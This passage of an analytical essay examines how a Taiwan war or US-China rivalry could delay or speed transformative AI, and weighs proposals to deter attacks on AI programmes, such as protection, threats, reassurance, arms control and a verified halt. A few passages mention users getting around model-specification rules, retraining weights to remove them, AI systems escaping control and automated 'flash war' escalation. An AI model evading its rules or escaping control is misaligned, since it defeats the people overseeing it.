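The forecast behind *AI 2027* gives a similar answer by a simpler method. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* quotes it as saying that about half of past progress came from better algorithms, so a two-year halt in compute growth would delay progress by one year. But the speed of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the rate at 5-fold a year from one family of models, with a 95% confidence interval from 2-fold to 10-fold.

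The delay could be longer because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which compute for experiments is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. In this model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI agents can do also grows half as fast. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would gradually fade too, and the delay would be between 1.2 years and the full two years. The paper also estimates that the slowdown implied by OpenAI's spending plans would delay agents able to do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. It uses data up to 2025, so the four-year difference is more informative than the dates.

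Some improvements in algorithms also help only when laboratories use more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the measured gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes of this kind, adopting the transformer design and better balancing the size of a model with its training data. If 88% of future gains also needed growing compute, a two-year halt would delay AI by about 1.9 years. That is close to the worst case for a halt of that length, but the halt could last longer. Laboratories could do little to make up for missing chips by training for longer, since Epoch AI expects the best training runs to reach their useful maximum of about nine months by around 2027.

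A laboratory could still keep growing by taking chips from other users. If a government gave its best laboratory five times as many chips, that would replace one normal year's growth in training compute and cut the delay in the main example from 1.2 years to 0.6. AI systems might also do so much of the research that chips mattered less. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an economic formula in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers could speed up software progress about 30-fold without any more compute. Epoch AI published evidence that makes this less likely, because the largest past advances in algorithms needed a great deal of compute to develop and test. A war that began after AI had automated most AI research might therefore delay transformative AI very little, but nobody knows how far research could go without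 more chips.

### How war could hasten AI

Governments have often sped up a technology in wartime by paying for several approaches at once and giving it first claim on scarce materials. The United States did both in the Manhattan Project, which produced a bomb about three years after the army took it over. In February 1942 American factories stopped making civilian cars so that they could produce tanks and aircraft. A president could similarly move data-centre chips from online shops to a national AI project and let the project's power stations skip environmental reviews.

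Wartime spending might speed up AI less than it sped up the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, or about 3% of American output. A wartime government would have trouble increasing that several times over, especially in a deep recession, and more money would not help if no chips were being made. The government's power to reassign existing chips and override local objections would be more useful.

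To cancel the 1.2-year delay by research alone, a government would have to make algorithms improve 15-fold a year instead of 3-fold. It would be easier to give the project five times as many chips and also achieve two years' worth of algorithmic progress each year, which together would cancel the delay. But the government could reassign those chips only once, and the calculation depends on researchers being able to work twice as fast even while every experiment competed for the same chips.

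War could also slow research. Secrecy would stop laboratories from learning from each other, and American laboratories could lose many of their best researchers, who come from China. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Tsien Hsue-shen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California, because it suspected him of being a communist. It let him leave for China in 1955, and he later led the Chinese missile programme. A similar purge of AI researchers would hurt American AI research and might help China's.

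The forum essay on Taiwan predicts that if leaders fighting a war came to see AI as decisive, the result would be attacks on chip plants and data centres, secret national projects, assassinations and little room for safety research. It also argues that mutual sabotage could delay AGI significantly. Looser rules would save time whether the war sped up or delayed AGI overall, because a laboratory that skips three months of testing can deploy a system three months earlier. Skipping tests would also create the dangers that the race models describe.

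### Rivalry without fighting

A long cold rivalry would give governments many of the same reasons to spend as a war would, without destroying any factories. American export controls would continue to slow China, so the rivalry would mainly delay the country that is behind. The leading country would probably reach transformative AI sooner than it would without the rivalry.

Some of this spending has begun. In January 2026 Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries. The American government has pressed Taiwan to move production abroad, and an American official said at a Taipei trade show that "concentration without resilience is a vulnerability", according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s chip prowess is built on democracy and rule of law* (2026). But TSMC says it is expanding in Arizona mainly because of demand for AI, so it might have built many of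 the plants there without any rivalry.

State money could matter more later, because the leading laboratories cannot indefinitely increase their compute faster than the world's chip output grows. They have done so by taking a larger share of that output and training for longer. If their compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip sales grow, while algorithms still improved 3-fold, they would make about three quarters of the usual progress each year. After four years they would be a year behind the old trend, almost as long a delay as a two-year halt would cause. A government that subsidised enough chip plants and power stations could prevent much of that slowdown.

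China and the United States would waste some money by building separate supply chains, because each would pay for things the other already had. But the extra chip plants would make the world less dependent on Taiwan, so a war in the 2030s would delay transformative AI less than a war now.

### Forecasts of a conflict

When the forum essay appeared, apparently in late 2025, the play-money prediction market Manifold put the chance of China invading Taiwan at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The essay's author thought 22% was a little high and had bet accordingly. Manifold's figures probably exclude blockades, and other markets gave limited conflict a higher chance. The figures are also about a year old, and much of the period they covered has passed without an invasion.

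Xi has ordered China's armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but that does not mean he has decided to attack. Chinese military pressure on the island was roughly steady in the first half of 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune, and flights near Taiwan fell sharply during Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Bloomberg's economists expect China to prefer pressure short of war, such as gradually taking control of the sea and air traffic around the island. That might never stop chip exports, but it would make an accident more likely by bringing the two militaries closer together.

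Few forecasts connect these risks to the date of AGI. According to the forum essay, most AI forecasters either ignore a Taiwan war or assume it would be about AI. China might instead attack for old political reasons before its leaders took AGI seriously. A forecaster who accepted Manifold's 37% chance of war and the example's delay of 1.2 years would expect AGI about five months later, provided it had not arrived before the war.

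Early AGI could also make war more likely. Defense One (2025), in its report on a Washington hearing, observed that China's pressure on Taiwan would look more menacing if Beijing expected AGI within four years. A war on that timeline could come in 2029 or earlier. Before 2028 the United States would have little advanced chip packaging of its own, so losing Taiwan then would slow AI more than losing it later. By 2030 the new American plants should be working, and AI systems may be doing enough of the research that a chip shortage matters less.

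## Proposals for removing the motive to attack

A government will attack a rival's AI programme only if it thinks attacking is better than waiting. Karl Mueller's chapter in the Perry World House and RAND collection describes three ways to change that judgement. The leading state can protect its programme so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure its rival that losing the race would be bearable.

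Each approach changes a different number in the worked example of preventive war, in which the laggard attacks even if the leader offers it the whole prize for this year. Any one of these changes would make it wait:

| Approach | What it changes | Starting value | The laggard waits if the value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Chance that an attack succeeds | 50% | below 30% |
| Threats | Cost of war to the attacker, as a share of the prize | 0.2 | above 0.4 |
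| Reassurance | Share of the prize the laggard expects to keep in later years | 0% | above about 22% |

Smaller changes add up. If protection cuts an attack's chance of success to 40% and threats raise its cost to 0.25, the laggard will wait as long as it expects to keep at least about 6% of the prize. But the approaches can conflict. A leader cannot both make its laboratories as secure as possible and leave them open to attack to show that it means no harm.

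### Protecting the programme

Mueller's protective measures include shooting down missiles, hiding facilities, hardening buildings and software, guarding staff against assassination or bribery, and keeping spare capacity at home or with allies. These measures work even if nobody can identify the attacker. But the owner has to pay for most of them in advance, and the attacker can look for whatever the owner has left unguarded. A low chance of success may not deter a cheap attack. If a hacking attempt costs 1 and success would be worth 1,000, it is worth trying even with a one-in-500 chance of success. Mueller also counts striking the rival's weapons first as protection, though that could start the war the leader wants to avoid.

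The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, relies mainly on protection. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare countermeasures against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their goal is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, not to win the race or slow it.

These proposals draw on the Cold War, when "riding out" a nuclear attack meant absorbing it before responding. In the 1950s, American bombers were based at a few known airfields, where a surprise attack might have destroyed most of them. Submarines and buried missiles later gave both superpowers a secure second-strike capability.

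A data centre that survives an attack can carry on with its work, but it cannot punish the attacker as a surviving submarine can. If the laggard fears that work, protection makes an attack less useful but does not remove the fear. Protection may also encourage an earlier attack. If a strike has a 50% chance of success today but would have only a 20% chance in 18 months, after the leader has spread its chips over more sites, the laggard has a reason not to wait for better intelligence.

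Mueller thinks most protective measures would not alarm a rival, because they add little offensive power. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose MAIM proposal relies on the threat of sabotage, worry that heavy protection would alarm one. Both can be right, because the effect depends on the measure. Spare electrical transformers and extra copies of a model threaten nobody, but missile defences that protect data centres might also weaken the rival's nuclear deterrent. The countermeasures in the Rideout strategy could look like preparations for war, depending on what they are.

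Protection also slows the leader down. If extra sites and security checks added 10% to a 12-month project, they would use up about five weeks of a lead that is now six to eight months. American companies might refuse such a delay, and Mueller notes that the government has limited influence over them. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of a competitive AI strategy. Measures that help a laboratory recover quickly from sabotage would also help it recover from its own accidents, so some of the spending would be worthwhile even if no attack came.

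### Threatening the attacker

Under MAIM, rivals use threats to stop the leader's programme, but the leader can also use threats to defend it. Mueller doubts that threatening to retaliate only against the attacker's own AI would be enough, because a laggard might willingly sacrifice its weaker projects to cripple the leader's. The leader would have to threaten something the laggard values more. Nuclear weapons probably deter a large missile attack on either country's AI industry but not a minor act of sabotage, and nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies.

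The leader could make its threats of retaliation more credible by putting likely targets near civilians, because an attack there would be more likely to provoke retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping these targets away from civilians, to save lives if deterrence fails.

Threats of retaliation deter least when the victim cannot trace the attack. Suppose sabotage would be worth 10 units to the state that is behind. If punishment were certain, a penalty of just over 10 would deter it. If the leader has a 20% chance of tracing the attack, and a 50% chance of then daring to retaliate, the chance of punishment is 10%, and the penalty has to exceed 100. A threat that large is also harder to believe. Mueller therefore thinks better methods of tracing attacks are clearly worthwhile, and adds that attacks small enough to hide may do less damage.

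Untraceable attacks also weaken reassurance. A leading state might share chips or profits with its rival on the condition that the rival did not sabotage its laboratories. But if the leading state could not tell whether a failed training run was sabotage, it might keep rewarding a rival that had broken the agreement, or punish one that had kept it.

### Reassuring the rival

Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well. He also wants the American government to stop exaggerating what AGI would do for its military power, but he expects exaggerated claims from companies seeking investment to keep more modest official statements from being heard.

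Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. They see two main difficulties. The penalty for breaking a promise of restraint may look large today but be trivial compared with what a dominant state could gain by breaking it. A country's intentions can also change, because new leaders take office or current ones come to like having so much power.

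Their mathematical model shows why the leader could not prove its good intentions simply by paying a large sum. Suppose the leader would lose 20 in a preventive war. A leader with no wish to dominate would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader that expected to gain 100 from domination would pay up to 120, because avoiding the war would also preserve its chance to dominate. It could therefore match any payment the peaceful leader would make. A penalty for breaking a promise is more useful, since only a leader that breaks the promise incurs it. But to restrain the aggressive leader in this example, the penalty would have to be at least 100.

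Reassurance is easier if the rival already doubts that the worst will happen. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States will get one if so, and an 80% chance that it would then use it against China. Multiplying these gives Beijing a 24% estimate of the chance of disaster. Persuading Beijing to lower the last figure to 40% would halve that estimate to 12%, even though it would still distrust the United States a good deal.

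### What the United States could do now

Regular diplomacy would give China some evidence of American intentions and show Washington whether its assurances were working. It could also draw attention to benefits that both countries would share, such as cures for diseases. But a country can easily give assurances it does not intend to keep, and the existing US-China talks have avoided the question of what a country may do with its lead. If the United States made a public promise, breaking it would at least damage its reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough, because American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to China and gained from it, and other countries could do little to punish a dominant United States.

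AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their systems should behave. A system that reliably followed such a rule would refuse to help the United States dominate China. At present, users can often get around rules like this, and anyone with the model's weights can cheaply retrain it to ignore them. China would also have to be sure that no secret system existed, and that the permitted systems would not help build a successor without the rule. Making the rule permanent might solve the commitment problem, but it could prevent developers from correcting an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong.

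Another idea is to build chips that enforce limits on what AI systems can do. Such limits could be harder to evade than written rules, but the technology might take several years to develop. Even then, a system that could not plan a cyberattack might still make scientific discoveries that led to new weapons.

Changes to American institutions would be easier to make but also easier to reverse. A president could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, but the next president could replace them. The government could publish rules for its own use of AI, audit compliance and restrict access to AI systems that lack safeguards. These measures would hinder an aggressive president but not stop one.

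The Pentagon develops its most secret weapons in Special Access Programs, and it shares details of some of them with only a few members of Congress. Patell and Guest suggest ending that restriction for weapons developed with AI and promising to use such weapons only against an aggressor. They recognise that this might frighten rivals by signalling that the weapons were coming.

Congress could also demand a say before the United States struck first, but the law would have to cover attacks by machines that might be over in an hour. A 2014 bill that never passed covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A public vote would warn the target, which would make a disarming first strike much harder, but a president who expected to win within hours might not ask for a vote. Some of these measures depend on a legislature that can embarrass the government,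 so China could not easily copy them if it took the lead.

### Measures that might bind a dominant state

One of the more speculative measures Patell and Guest consider is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it tried to dominate a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might decide that domination was worth the loss, or try to recover the chips by force, but it would then have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. Keeping chips abroad would also expose them to theft and sabotage, so the United States would give up some protection to reassure China.

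"Active shields" would be weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. They would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal and if nobody could trick them. The United States might fake an attack on itself to unlock them, while China might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A simpler weapon might disable itself whenever it entered Chinese airspace. That would be easier to check, but it would also prevent the weapon from retaliating against targets in China.

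The last idea is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts power to American military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. A rival might forge the signal to disable American defences, and the United States might build new systems without the switch. Patell and Guest point to a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. European governments triggered this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions, so even an automatic penalty can depend on governments being willing to enforce it.

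These three measures come closest to solving the commitment problem, because they could still restrain the United States if its intentions changed. They are also the measures it is least likely to accept, and Patell and Guest doubt that it should accept them today. The easier measures might calm a rival that was unsure of American intentions, but not one convinced that it faced domination.

### Mutual restraint and resilience

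Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which combines protection with reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, avoid falling far behind, and prepare its infrastructure and public services to keep working through attacks and accidents.

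Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to advance much faster in some fields than in others. He therefore thinks there would be no single moment when one country could dominate the other. He worries more about a growing number of smaller dangers, such as engineered diseases and AI systems that escape control.

Like a promise not to dominate, a promise not to attack can be broken, and a laggard could break it if it saw its last chance disappearing. Mazarr's strategy therefore depends heavily on his forecast that progress will be gradual, so that neither country pulls far ahead. If he is right, neither side would have much reason for a late attack, and his measures would mainly prevent misunderstandings. He accepts that a sudden breakthrough could change this. Resilience would then be the most useful part of his strategy, because it does not depend on trust.

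### Arms control and an AI cartel

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, think AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look alike, so inspectors would need detailed access to tell them apart. Both are also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so this access would expose valuable secrets. Nuclear power was easier to inspect because a visit to a power station revealed little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

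One proposal is to make military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI itself. Governments could require military systems to carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or stay on separate networks. This has some precedent in rocketry. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. They later put missiles in remote underground silos and launched space rockets from above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart.

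Under one proposal, a cartel of leading states and companies would set rules, audit its members and require outsiders to follow the rules if they wanted to buy military AI. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry, for example, faced possible losses of $600 million a year from being shut out of markets under the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI companies might similarly accept rules to keep their military customers.

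The cartel could reduce the fear that any cargo ship or delivery drone might be a disguised weapon. It would do much less to reduce the fear of a civilian laboratory close to building superintelligence, because the laboratory would not be breaking any rule about military AI. Vaynman and Volpe also say the cartel could work only if cheating brought a small and brief advantage, and if reaching AGI first did not allow a state to eliminate its rivals. The cartel therefore suits a world in which the motive for a late attack is already weak.

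### A verified halt

A halt to superintelligence research would deal with the motive more directly, by preventing the shift in power that the state falling behind fears. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt this research. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any computing cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

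The limit on clusters is so low because a large cluster could reach the training limit quickly. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the training limit. Suppose a country had 10 million such chips and inspectors missed 1% of them. Those 100,000 chips, if connected, could reach the limit in about seven hours. Better training methods would also weaken the training limit over time. If they improved 3-fold a year despite the treaty, a permitted run after four years could match one that needs 81 times as much compute today. The draft therefore also bans dangerous AI research, which is much harder to detect than a data centre.

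In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is more hopeful about verification than Vaynman and Volpe. A few companies supply nearly all advanced chips, so governments could track where the chips go and account for how their owners use them. Special hardware might prove that a system met agreed standards without revealing other secrets about it. Inspectors could use similar methods to check a halt, though Brundage does not propose one. A halt might be easier to check than rules for military AI, because inspectors would need to know only whether a cluster was training a large model, not what the model was for.

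Verification would also reduce the danger of attacking by mistake. In the earlier example of China watching 100 American training runs, about two thirds of its alarms were false. If inspections cut the rate at which analysts mistook an ordinary run for a threatening one from 10% to 1%, fewer than one in five alarms would be false.

Someone would still have to respond to a real violation. Brundage suggests cutting off the offender's chips or switching them off remotely, then imposing tariffs and wider sanctions, with military action by a coalition as a last resort. He says this would differ from an ordinary preventive strike because the target would have broken a known rule. That difference would help a coalition win support against a small country. But if the United States or China broke the treaty, the others would again have to choose between accepting the danger and attacking a nuclear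 power. Cutting off chips would also work less well against China if it made enough of its own. A halt would make a choice between danger and war less likely, provided both governments expected to detect cheating early enough for sanctions to work.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives. In her chapter for the Perry World House and RAND collection, she argues that rivals who cannot see each other's progress will assume the worst. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker and more open race would shorten the uncertain period.

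Kreps also thinks AGI could help governments avoid war by forecasting how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. Countries would keep their own systems but agree on common methods for testing them. Such forecasts might expose a misunderstanding before it became a crisis, but each government would have to trust a system whose predictions about nuclear war nobody could test. The forecasts would also become available only after the period she considers most dangerous.

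Brundage thinks the speed of AI progress is itself dangerous. He predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks competition already leads companies to cut corners. They once held back some models for many months, but now often give outside testers only days or weeks. He also fears a "flash war" in which automated systems escalate before anyone can stop them.

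Their forecasts explain part of the disagreement. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so she has more reason to worry about a long period of suspicion. Shortening that period reduces the total risk of war only if moving faster does not make each year much more dangerous. A 3% annual risk over ten years adds up to 26%, about the same as a 10% annual risk over three years (27%).

Kreps's argument also assumes that governments could follow each other's progress through test results, computing power and published information about models. She admits that a state hoping for a temporary advantage might prefer secrecy, and a faster race would make even a short period of secrecy more valuable. Brundage also wants openness, but through audits and agreed standards. Governments could adopt many of the measures Kreps wants, such as tracking computing power and auditing hardware, without speeding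 up.
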